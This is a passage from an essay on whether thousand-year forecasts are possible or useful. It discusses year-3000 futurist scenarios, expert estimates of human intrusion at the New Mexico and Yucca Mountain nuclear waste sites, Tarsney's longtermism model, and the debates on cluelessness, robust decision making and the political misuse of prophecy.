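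Sardar published his own predictions for the year 3000, including a life expectancy of 125 to 160 years and a population of 30 billion. He expected people to share the Earth with new kinds of humans that they had created, and Western civilisation as we know it to be gone. He argued that civilisations rise and fall in cycles of 500 to 600 years. He dated the rise of Europe from Portugal's exploration of Africa in 1413, which placed the First World War almost exactly 500 years later.

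The starting date is a matter of choice. Counting from Charlemagne's coronation in 800 puts the end by 1400, while counting from Columbus's voyage in 1492 allows it to come as late as 2092. All these dates fall before 3000, so if such cycles exist, the prediction of what will have happened by then doesn't depend on the starting date. But the phrase "as we know it" makes the prediction very hard to prove wrong. The Western civilisation of 1026 no longer exists as people knew it then, although people still worship in some of its churches.

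Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, compared ways of forecasting 500 to 1,000 years ahead. He recommended combining several methods, looking as far back as one looks forward, studying large historical patterns, and concentrating on major breaks in how people understand the world. In *Epistemes and the Long Term Future* (2002), he had criticised forecasts for assuming that the framework of knowledge around them would stay the same, an objection similar to Popper's.

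Looking back as far as one looks forward is sensible because it at least shows how much can change. But Inayatullah used no quantitative studies, and no one has a set of completed thousand-year forecasts for comparing the methods. His recommendations are therefore reasoned advice about how to think, and there is no evidence yet that forecasters who follow them are more accurate.

### What will still be scarce

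*Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, also published essays about the next thousand years. One of them, *The Computer-Mediated Economy*, begins by looking back a thousand years, much as Inayatullah advised. It notes that markets have lasted for at least 10,000 years and expects them to exist in another thousand. This is Gott's reasoning without his formula, which would give markets a 91% chance of lasting that long. The essay also guesses that computerised agents will handle most transactions.

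In its most interesting prediction, the essay suggests that talent, whether artistic, athletic, intellectual or entrepreneurial, will still be scarce in a thousand years. Land was once the scarcest resource, then capital, and now labour. The essayist admits that it is difficult to predict what will be scarce so far ahead.

This prediction covers what will happen, but not how or when, and some of it is quite plausible. If people still hold races, only one of them can be the fastest. The prediction about intellectual talent, however, depends on whether the transition to superintelligence happens. The essayist raises the possibility of new intelligent life forms, some of them electronic. If engineers could copy a gifted electronic mind as easily as a file, its abilities might be no scarcer than the hardware to run it.

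The essayist states that all the projections assume knowledge keeps advancing, so they are conditional forecasts. The essayist also notes that someone looking back from the year 1001 to the year 1 would have seen almost no technological advance in Western Europe. What a forecaster expects from the next thousand years can therefore depend on which thousand years they look back on.

### Ten thousand years under New Mexico

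The engineers of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant had to estimate probabilities, unlike the futurists, who could leave them out because nothing depended on their answers. The plant is a repository for waste from making nuclear weapons, 655 metres underground in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Under federal rules from 1985, the government had to estimate how much radioactive material might escape over 10,000 years, taking into account any significant event with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in that time.

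*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, tried to estimate the danger that people who had forgotten about the buried waste would drill into it. This was the main danger, because calculations suggested that nothing would leave an undisturbed repository for 50,000 years.

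Sandia asked 71 people and organisations for nominations and received 126. From the 70 nominees who applied, three professors chose 16 experts, whose fields ranged from physics and law to futures research. The experts formed four teams of four. Gordon, who later wrote half of the year-3000 scenarios, was in the Boston team. The novelist Gregory Benford, who later commented on Vinge's Singularity, was in the Southwest team. The experts visited the site and were trained in estimating probabilities. Over the next two months they each spent about two weeks on the problem, and specialists then questioned them about their estimates.

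Each team chose its own method. The Boston team started with ways the waste could be disturbed, such as drilling or building a dam, and worked back to the kinds of society that might disturb it. The Southwest team worked forward from two questions: whether the United States would keep control of the area, and whether technology would advance, decline or alternate between the two. One of the two Washington teams built its futures around how much people would consume. The other combined different levels of wealth, government control, climate and resource prices.

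The Southwest and first Washington teams put the chance of any intrusion in 10,000 years at about 1% to 7%, depending on the future they considered. The other two teams estimated the number of boreholes instead. According to the summary by Hora and colleagues, they expected 0.86 and 0.93 boreholes per square mile, all within the first 300 to 500 years, because the oil, gas and minerals would be gone by then.

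The 0.93 from the second Washington team does not match the team's own worked calculation:

1. For the first 200 years after the repository closes, the team gave a 70% chance of rising resource prices. It gave a 40% chance of drilling if prices rose and 20% if they did not, or 34% overall.
2. Nobody would drill at the site unless government control failed, which had a 20% chance. Multiplying gives 6.8%.
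3. If drilling did happen, the team expected an average of two wells per square mile, which makes about 0.14 wells.
4. The same steps for the next 300 years give a 4.9% chance of drilling and about 0.10 wells.

The total is about 0.23 wells per square mile, a quarter of the published 0.93. Using the 80% chance that government control holds, instead of the 20% chance that it fails, gives exactly the published figure, so it looks like a mistake. If so, the close agreement between the two teams was a coincidence. The fourth step has another problem, because the team elsewhere put the chance of control failing after the first 200 years at 67%. Using that figure would raise the total to about 0.5 wells per square mile.

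A borehole in a given square mile may miss the waste. If the waste lay under a fifth of a square mile and people drilled at random, the Boston team's figure would mean about a 16% chance of a hit, and the corrected Washington figure about 4%. The teams' drilling forecasts were therefore closer than their different units suggest.

The teams differed more about other dangers. Three members of the second Washington team expected one or two attempts at scientific or archaeological investigation every thousand years if government control failed, and the fourth expected one every two thousand years. They gave each attempt a 1% to 5% chance of reaching the waste. Over 10,000 years, these figures imply about a one in five chance that researchers reach the waste, well above the first two teams' estimate for intrusions of every kind.

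Hora and colleagues refused to combine the four teams' results, because the teams had defined intrusion differently and a dam might do much less harm than a borehole. They thought the qualitative findings were perhaps the most valuable part of the work. The teams broadly agreed that no government was likely to control the site for 10,000 years, and that people might forget what was there.

Two teams wanted the government to consider leaving the site unmarked, since a monument might attract people, but a later panel concluded in *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* that the site must be marked. Sandia's experts also had to estimate how long markers would survive and whether they would deter people. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how these judgments were used to derive an intrusion rate that changed over time.

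The regulators largely did without such forecasts. Their 1996 rules required the Department of Energy to assume that future society would resemble the present one, and to base the rate of deep drilling on the rate over the previous hundred years in the surrounding region. This gave about 47 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, around 140 times the Boston team's estimate.

Most of that gap arises because the experts thought that the government would probably keep drillers away for a time and that the resources would then run out, while the rule extends a century of drilling for a hundred centuries. As a prediction, the rule is almost certainly wrong, because no region has that much oil. It is safer as a test, because a repository that can withstand so many boreholes can also withstand a few. However, its answer was not stable. After a drilling boom, the same method gave about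 99 boreholes per square kilometre in the department's 2019 application.

### A million years at Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste, including spent fuel from power stations, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to base its safety standard for the site on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. Congress also asked the Academy whether anyone could make scientifically supportable predictions of the chance that people would break into the repository over 10,000 years.

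In 1995 the Academy's committee found no scientific basis for estimating the probability of an intrusion, or for assuming that guards and warning signs would prevent one. But it thought scientists could assess most of the geological and physical processes for about a million years, because the site's basic geology would remain stable for about that long. It also saw no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years, since the greatest risk might come much later, after the waste containers had corroded.

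A million-year forecast about rock can be better founded than a hundred-year forecast about politics, because geologists can compare their models with traces of past earthquakes, eruptions and climates at the same site, and because publishing a forecast does not change how the rock behaves.

The agency nevertheless set a limit of 10,000 years in 2001. In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down that limit because the law required the standard to be consistent with the Academy's findings, and the Academy had rejected such a cut-off. The agency's new standard, issued in 2008, allowed a person living nearby to receive 15 millirem of radiation a year from the repository for the first 10,000 years, and 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

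Calculating a dose requires assumptions about who will live near the mountain and what they will eat and drink. The agency specified a person who drinks two litres of local well water a day and has the diet and way of life of people now living in the Amargosa Valley, rather than trying to forecast how future residents would live. The Department of Energy had to allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but the rules barred it from projecting changes in society, technology or human biology.

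The agency handled intrusion in the same way. The department had to assume that somebody looking for water, using today's methods, drills a single hole through a waste container and into the groundwater below. It also had to assume that this happens at the earliest time when a container would be too corroded for the drillers to notice. Setting the date therefore requires an estimate of how fast the metal corrodes, but not of when people will forget about the site. The result is a conditional forecast of the harm one such hole would do.

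Hora and colleagues, who worked on the New Mexico site, disagreed with this approach. They argued that a complex analysis always contains human judgment, and that the only choice is whether to collect it openly or leave it hidden. Assuming that a person in the year 500,000 will live like a resident of present-day Nevada is also a judgment about society, and it is absurd as a prediction. Another study of desert waste sites in Nevada, *Assessing the Probability of Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (2001), turned to expert judgment because more data could not appreciably reduce the uncertainty about future societies.

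That reply is strongest when the choice between sites depends on how likely an intrusion is. A fixed scenario can show which repository would leak less after someone drills into it, but not whether people are more likely to drill at one site than another. The Academy's committee knew this, and advised putting the repository somewhere without attractive resources. When a design is being tested, a fixed scenario prevents anyone from making a bad repository pass by predicting that society will behave well.

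### Which of these forecasts anyone can check

| Forecast | Probabilities | What people can check early | Future society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-3000 panel and scenarios | None, only scores from 1 to 5 | Dated events in the stories | Described in detail |
| Humanity 3000 and Sardar | None | Very little | Described, often with the author's hopes |
| *The Computer-Mediated Economy* | None | The growth of services within a century | Described, if knowledge advances |
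| New Mexico expert teams | Yes, or expected numbers | Prices, government control and drilling in the first centuries | Forecast with probabilities |
| Yucca Mountain standard | For physical processes but not for intrusion | Corrosion, water flow and other parts of the physical model | Fixed by rule |

Some of the earliest dates in the futurists' stories have passed. One panelist, Allen Tough, began his scenario with an amateur astronomer in Melbourne picking up an alien signal on 18 February 2007, which did not happen. Nordley's timeline for 2000 to 2025 correctly included private spacecraft in orbit, but it also included independence for Scotland, Quebec and Kurdistan, which did not happen either. It included the defeat of viral disease as well, but a coronavirus killed millions of people in the early 2020s.

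These hits and misses neither support nor refute what the two men claimed about the year 3000, because scenarios are not predictions and the later events hardly depend on the earlier ones. The economic essayist took more of a risk by expecting trade in services to "totally dominate" trade in goods within a century, although someone would have to define total domination before the forecast could be checked.

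The New Mexico estimates will be easier to test because they include probabilities for particular events in the first 200 years after the repository closes. The repository is still open, so that period has not begun. If government control of the site failed within a few decades of closure, that would be evidence against a team that gave it an 80% chance of lasting two centuries. The failure could still be bad luck, though, and there is only one such site on which to test the estimate.

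## Whether uncertain forecasts are worth making

A forecast is worth making if it leads somebody to a better decision, and how accurate it has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a treaty on land rights beyond Earth would take 1 unit of effort to negotiate and would prevent 20 units of harm if people live permanently away from Earth in 3026. The treaty is worth having if the chance of that outcome is above 5%. In an earlier example, possible unforeseen discoveries left a forecaster with a credence anywhere from 21% to 86%. Even this wide range lies entirely above 5%, so she can recommend the treaty. If the treaty took 10 units of effort, the chance would have to be above 50%, and she could not tell from her forecast whether to recommend it.

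A forecast used to negotiate a treaty today is worth much less if diplomats in 2900 could negotiate the same treaty just as easily, since they would know far more about who was likely to live where. A thousand-year forecast is mainly useful today for decisions whose effects last that long and that later people can't easily make or undo.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Crow and Sarewitz called predictability "irrelevant" and wanted resilient institutions instead of accurate predictions. A good fire service, for example, does not need to know where the next fire will start.

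Bostrom replies that this advice relies on prediction. His reply applies to resilience too, because choosing a resilient institution means predicting what it will have to withstand. For example, a fire service whose ladders reach the sixth floor is resilient only while nobody builds much higher. Bostrom accepts that flexible plans are often a good idea, but thinks there may be traps that people can avoid only by foreseeing them.

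His reply is correct, but most of the predictions it requires are short-range. The fire service can buy longer ladders when taller buildings go up, so it only has to look ahead as far as the time it takes to order them. If people can notice a problem and fix it within 20 years, they need forecasts of about 20 years, even if they want their institution to last a thousand. Fifty generations of planners could each look 20 years ahead, using the latest information, and together cover the thousand years.

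The reply supports longer forecasts when nobody can correct a mistake in time, as with forgotten buried nuclear waste. But even then a planner may need to know very little about the distant future. She doesn't need to know anything about the society of 3026 to be confident that a species that dies out this century will still be extinct then, unless someone learns to bring it back.

### Tarsney's model

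In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that it is irrational to be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead. Longtermists answer that the far future may contain so many people that even a tiny chance of helping them matters more than anything else. To find out when each side is right, Tarsney built a model that compares two ways of spending $1 million.

1. Spending the money on public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. This is the unit of benefit in the model.
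2. Spending it on reducing the risk of extinction would raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists in the year 3022 by a small amount, p.
3. This difference lasts until a later event cancels it. A disaster might destroy the civilisation that the money had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place anyway. Such events happen at an average rate of r per year.
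4. The probability that no such event has happened t years after 3022 is e^(−rt).
5. The benefit is therefore p multiplied by the sum, over all future years, of the value of having a civilisation in that year times e^(−rt).

In symbols, with v(t) for the value of having a civilisation in year t, the benefit is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

The probability that the effect lasts from 3022 to 4022 is e^(−1000r), which is about 37% if r is 0.1% a year and 0.005% if r is 1%.

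In the model, the thousand years before 3022 affect the result only through p. Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. He assumed that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, they could raise the chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is two trillionths of a percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

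He considered two assumptions about growth. Under the first, people stay on Earth, and their civilisation produces as much value each year as it does now, for up to 500 million years. Under the second, they start settling other stars in 3022 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people at each star. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they have filled the Milky Way.

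The table shows the results. A benefit of 1 means that reducing extinction risk does exactly as much good as the health spending.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | Chance the effect lasts 1,000 years after 3022 | Benefit with space settlement | Benefit if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
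| 0.001% | 99% | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 47 million | 0.012 |

If people settle space, reducing extinction risk does more good when r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.0135%, or one event every 7,400 years on average. If people stay on Earth, r has to be below about 0.0000012%, or one event every 83 million years.

The results are so sensitive to r because a lower rate gives the civilisation more time to grow. When the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, the total benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴, so cutting r to a tenth multiplies the benefit by 10,000, compared with only ten if there is no growth.

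At the threshold of 0.0135%, the yearly benefit peaks about 22,000 years after 3022. On Tarsney's figures, the first thousand years after 3022 contribute less than 0.01% of the total benefit. Someone who doubts that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead is unlikely to be persuaded by a calculation that depends on the next 20,000 or 70,000 years.

### Tarsney's doubts about his own model

Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1% a year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 10⁻²⁰. Estimates of the present risks to humanity offer some guidance. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.7%. Other published estimates generally imply at least 0.01%, which is close to the threshold that assumes space settlement.

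The risk could be much lower after 3022 if people have spread out and survived an unusually dangerous period. But Popper's problem of future knowledge applies here too. Tarsney points out that today's most worrying threats were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, and that future technology may bring others.

The other inputs are also very uncertain. It would not be absurd to assume that $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, or that a future civilisation confined to the Solar System would produce a hundred times as much value as today's. If both were true, r would only have to be below 0.6% a year, which is 500,000 times the original Earth-bound threshold.

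Tarsney therefore averaged over different possibilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no more than one in a million. The chance that both are true is one in a million. If they are, the benefit is at least 47 million units, so this very unlikely future alone adds about 47 units to the average benefit, which makes reducing extinction risk about 47 times better than health spending.

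Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry that the case for longtermism depends on taking reasoning about tiny probabilities to fanatical extremes. In some versions of the argument, nearly all of longtermism's advantage depends on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Philosophers call such choices Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God. With more optimistic inputs, the argument depends on much larger probabilities, but those inputs are themselves forecasts of the far future.

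He also assumed that a surviving civilisation is better than none. If civilisations drift unpredictably between good and terrible conditions, making one survive might do almost no good on average. He doubts that the good and the bad would balance so exactly, but thinks the possibility deserves study.

### Does longtermism require far-future forecasts?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from how long humanity might last. It could last 200,000 more years if it survives as long as a typical mammal species, or a billion if it survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reply to the objection that nobody can predict the effects of their actions so far ahead. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls unpredictably while it is on the grass but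 stays put once it falls into a hole. In this comparison, extinction is one hole and survival is a shallower one. They argue that people can improve the far future by changing which of these states the world ends up in.

*Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism* concludes that considering far-future effects doesn't necessarily require predicting what will happen in the far future, because the world could enter some of these lasting states soon. That is true of entering a state, but the claim that the world will stay in it is a conditional forecast over the whole period. This forecast is very safe for extinction but much less safe for good government or a set of moral values.

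The strength of the argument also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people, so the defence would save an expected 50 million lives at $400 each. Short-term charities save lives at a cost of about £2,500 each.

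But if the risk of extinction were a constant 0.1% per century, humanity would last another 1,000 centuries on average, and the defence would cost about $4,000 per life. At a risk of 1% per century, it would cost about $40,000. The $400 figure therefore requires a small but real chance that the risk falls very low and stays there for a very long time. Greaves and colleagues think it would be hubris to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity will not last a billion years. This is a reasonable point about overconfidence, but it makes the result depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

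### Thorstad's objections

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that far-future benefits may outweigh everything else in a few decisions, but argues that such decisions are much rarer than many longtermists suppose. His main example of a possible case is the US Congress's decision to fund a search for large asteroids. The search cost $70 million and has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. He estimates that it cost about $7 for each future life saved, assuming ten trillion future people.

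His numbers aren't quite consistent. He says that such asteroids hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries and an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Multiplying the two chances gives a cost of about $42,000 per life. The $7 figure is correct only if one in a million is the chance that an asteroid causes extinction this century. With 100 trillion future people, the $42,000 would fall to $4,200, so even in this favourable case the answer depends on a very long-range population forecast.

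For most other decisions, he argues, effects fade sooner than people expect. The populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war levels by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Apparent exceptions include the African slave trade, which may have permanently reduced trust in the regions that suffered most, and the introduction of the plough, which may have affected how men and women divide work. But other researchers dispute many of these findings.

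This is useful evidence about how long effects last, though it mostly concerns how places recover after a disaster. A golf-ball argument is about the rare disaster from which nobody recovers, and no study of surviving cities can show how often that happens.

Thorstad's second objection is that good and bad effects tend to cancel out when averaged, which philosophers call washing out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still very hard to say whether it did so for the better. A forecaster with little evidence about an action's far-future effects should start by treating good and bad effects as about equally likely.

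He shows how this affects the use of a forecast. Suppose that before seeing the forecast she expects no effect on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The forecast has no bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of s. She should then multiply the predicted benefit by

D = 1/(1 + s²/σ²)

If s and σ are equal, she keeps half of the predicted benefit. If s is ten times σ, she keeps about 1%, so a forecast that some policy will save a million lives should lead her to expect about 10,000. A noisy forecast still has some value, and whether that value is enough depends on what else she could do with the money.

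Thorstad adds that people can choose only from options they have thought of. For example, treating seventeen particular children for blindness on exactly the right days might greatly improve the course of history. Nobody could identify those children, so a donor has to choose among ordinary charities, whose long-run effects are probably modest. He grants that research can help people find better options, though perhaps not ones this hard to identify.

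Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* similarly distinguishes a minimal longtermism, which is all that the standard arguments establish, from a more expansive one. The minimal view fits Thorstad's position fairly well. It would justify a few very long forecasts, mainly about extinction and other lasting changes, but would give no general reason to forecast life in 3026.

### Cluelessness

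An older problem applies to everyone who cares about the consequences of their actions. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which leads, many generations later, to the birth of Adolf Hitler. Any ordinary action might have huge effects that nobody can foresee, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

There is often an easy reply. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than someone who would prevent one, so the two possibilities cancelled and he could ignore them. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for simple cases but not for complex ones, in which people have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects and can't tell how to weigh them. Distributing bed nets, for example, prevents deaths from malaria, but it may also affect population growth, the economy and government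 services.

Suppose a health programme saves 1,000 lives now, and in the long run will either save a million more or cause a million deaths. If the chance of the good outcome is 50%, the long-run effects cancel out on average. At 51% they add an average of 20,000 lives saved, and at 49% they subtract 20,000. Whether the programme is a good idea therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely.

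Cluelessness about long-run effects is a problem for health spending as well as for longtermist projects. A donor who ignores the far future is acting as if the chance that a donation improves it were almost exactly 50%. This may be the most sensible assumption, but it is still an assumption about the far future. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if a person's evidence supports only a range of probabilities, she may be unable to say even that fighting malaria is better than granting wishes to sick children. Few people will accept this conclusion, but it is hard to avoid without either giving the far future less weight or finding reasons to narrow the range.

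### Robust decision making

Thorstad reports that experts on very long-term risks increasingly use methods that list and manage possible dangers without estimating how likely they are. He takes this as evidence that the experts themselves doubt such estimates.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, described one such method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test plans against a very large number of scenarios, without first ranking the scenarios by probability. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them, then search for scenarios in which it fails, improve it and test it again.

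They often compare plans by regret, which is the difference between a plan's result in a given scenario and the best result any plan could have achieved there. The table gives an invented example of a city choosing a sea wall, with costs that include construction and flood damage.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises a little | Cost if it rises moderately | Cost if it rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
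| Low wall | 1 | 7 | 20 | 12 |
| High wall | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Low wall that builders can raise later | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The adjustable wall is the best plan in only one of the three scenarios, but in the other two it costs at most 2 more than the best plan. The city can choose it without estimating how likely each scenario is.

The city can bring probabilities back at the end, to work out what it would have to believe to prefer another plan. With only two possible outcomes, a small rise or a large one, the ordinary low wall would be cheaper on average only if the chance of a small rise were above about 91%. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree that it is lower than that, which is often much easier than agreeing on a forecast.

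The method still requires judgments about the future, because analysts have to choose the scenarios. If they leave out a rise of 20 metres, they are treating it as too unlikely to matter. If they include it, all three walls may fail, and they must then decide how much to spend preparing for it. Over a thousand years, the scenarios might include a city that people have abandoned and one that they have moved out to sea, and no wall will perform well in both.

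The adjustable plan also needs someone to adjust it. It is fair to assume that a large city will have people to do this over the next century, but much less safe to assume it over a thousand years, and a nuclear waste repository has to work even if nobody remembers it is there. So robust decision making is a good alternative to precise probabilities when people will keep revisiting a decision, but a less complete one when they have to leave it alone.

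### Planning for a thousand years

Bruce Tonn, an American scholar of planning, has argued for looking much further ahead than governments do. He proposed 500-year planning in 1986 and integrated 1,000-year planning in 2004. Some problems, such as climate change and nuclear waste, last for many centuries, and a solution to one can make another worse. For example, countries that replace coal with nuclear power reduce carbon emissions but produce more nuclear waste.

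A plan differs from a forecast because planners can revise it when circumstances change. If people revised a thousand-year plan every 30 years and kept 90% of it each time, only about 3% of the original would remain after 33 revisions. The original planners therefore shouldn't spend much effort on what people ought to do in 2900. The plan would be useful mainly for its effect on the first few decades, if it stopped people from using up or destroying things their descendants could not replace.

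Tonn's proposal supports long horizons more than it supports detailed predictions. Physicists can tell planners with great confidence that some waste will stay dangerous for a thousand years. Planners need to know this, but they don't need to know what kind of government will be guarding the waste.

### Prophecy and political power

Even a forecast that could help somebody may do more harm than good. Karl Popper thought that belief in historical prophecy had helped cause the worst crimes of his time, and he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of fascist and communist beliefs in historical destiny. People who are sure that history leads to a perfect society can come to accept deaths along the way as necessary and treat opponents as obstacles to something inevitable. Popper preferred small reforms because people can see what each one does and reverse it if it goes wrong.

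A defender can reply that a forecast of 60% does not make an outcome inevitable. Longtermists also want to change the future, which would be pointless if history had a fixed destination. These replies answer Popper's objection to destiny, but not his worry about sacrificing people for the future. If 100 trillion people are likely to live in the future, a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives on average. A ruler could use that figure to justify killing thousands of people now.

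The ruler could not reliably tell whether the killings lowered or raised the risk, and violence on that scale could easily start a war. Greaves and colleagues also limit their moral conclusion, saying that people must take the action with the best effects when those effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Such limits matter more than the accuracy of the forecast, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could be wrong about what people are morally permitted to do to one another.

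The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* (2026) is about prediction and power, argues that predictions about people can be used to control them. If a bank predicts that someone will not repay a loan and refuses to lend to her, it never finds out whether it was wrong. Thousand-year forecasts can have similar effects long before their date arrives. If a company persuades governments that its technology is bound to shape the next thousand years, they may give it money and favourable laws that make the prediction more likely to come true.

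This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast and what it assumes. It is a weaker reason for careful people to stop forecasting, since companies and politicians would carry on with nobody offering different probabilities. Critics also need some view of the future to argue that a supposedly inevitable outcome is avoidable.

### Forecasts that nobody lives to check

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology using growth curves, has remarked that time horizons of centuries are suited to fantasy. That is a fair criticism of many stories about the year 3000, in which nearly every date and invention could be changed without making the story less plausible. But it doesn't apply to a forecast that rules out something people might have expected, such as energy use on Earth growing by 2% a year until 3026.

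Modis's complaint also raises a problem of accountability. Someone who makes a forecast for 3026 will have been dead for centuries by the time it can be checked, so she doesn't risk her reputation as she might with a forecast for next year. She can still gain attention and book sales now. This gives her a reason to be more dramatic and confident than her evidence allows, and readers who know this have good reason to discount what she says.

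Others can still check some of a forecaster's behaviour during her lifetime. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that people will live permanently away from Earth in 3026. If her credences are consistent, she should expect her figure in ten years to be 60% on average, because if she expected it to be higher, she should raise it today. Her figure will move as she learns more, but if it rises every year for decades, she has probably been too slow to respond to the evidence. She can also say in advance which events in the next 50 years would change her mind.

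These checks can expose carelessness, but a forecaster could pass all of them and still be badly wrong about 3026. The checks would also take decades to apply. Until then, a reader can reasonably give the forecaster's reasons more weight than her numbers.

### Imagining without predicting

The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson has set many of his books in the future, but he denies that anyone can predict it. His novel *2312* describes people living throughout the solar system three centuries from now. He has compared science fiction to a pair of 3D glasses. One lens shows a serious attempt to picture a possible future, and the other shows a metaphor for the present. Together they give the reader a sense that history is in motion and that people can change the present.

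On this view, a story about 3026 can be worth writing even if its writer assigns it no probability and nothing in it comes true. It might lead readers to notice an assumption they had never questioned, or to want something they had thought impossible.

Stories can mislead, because readers tend to find a vivid future more likely than it is. If a novelist shows people living happily on Mars, readers may conclude that damage to the Earth matters less, which assumes that such a settlement is likely. Kim Stanley Robinson argued in his novel *Aurora* (2015) that humans may never be able to live on planets around other stars. The novel can't prove this, but a reader who had taken interstellar settlement for granted might reasonably consider it less likely after thinking through the biological problems he describes.
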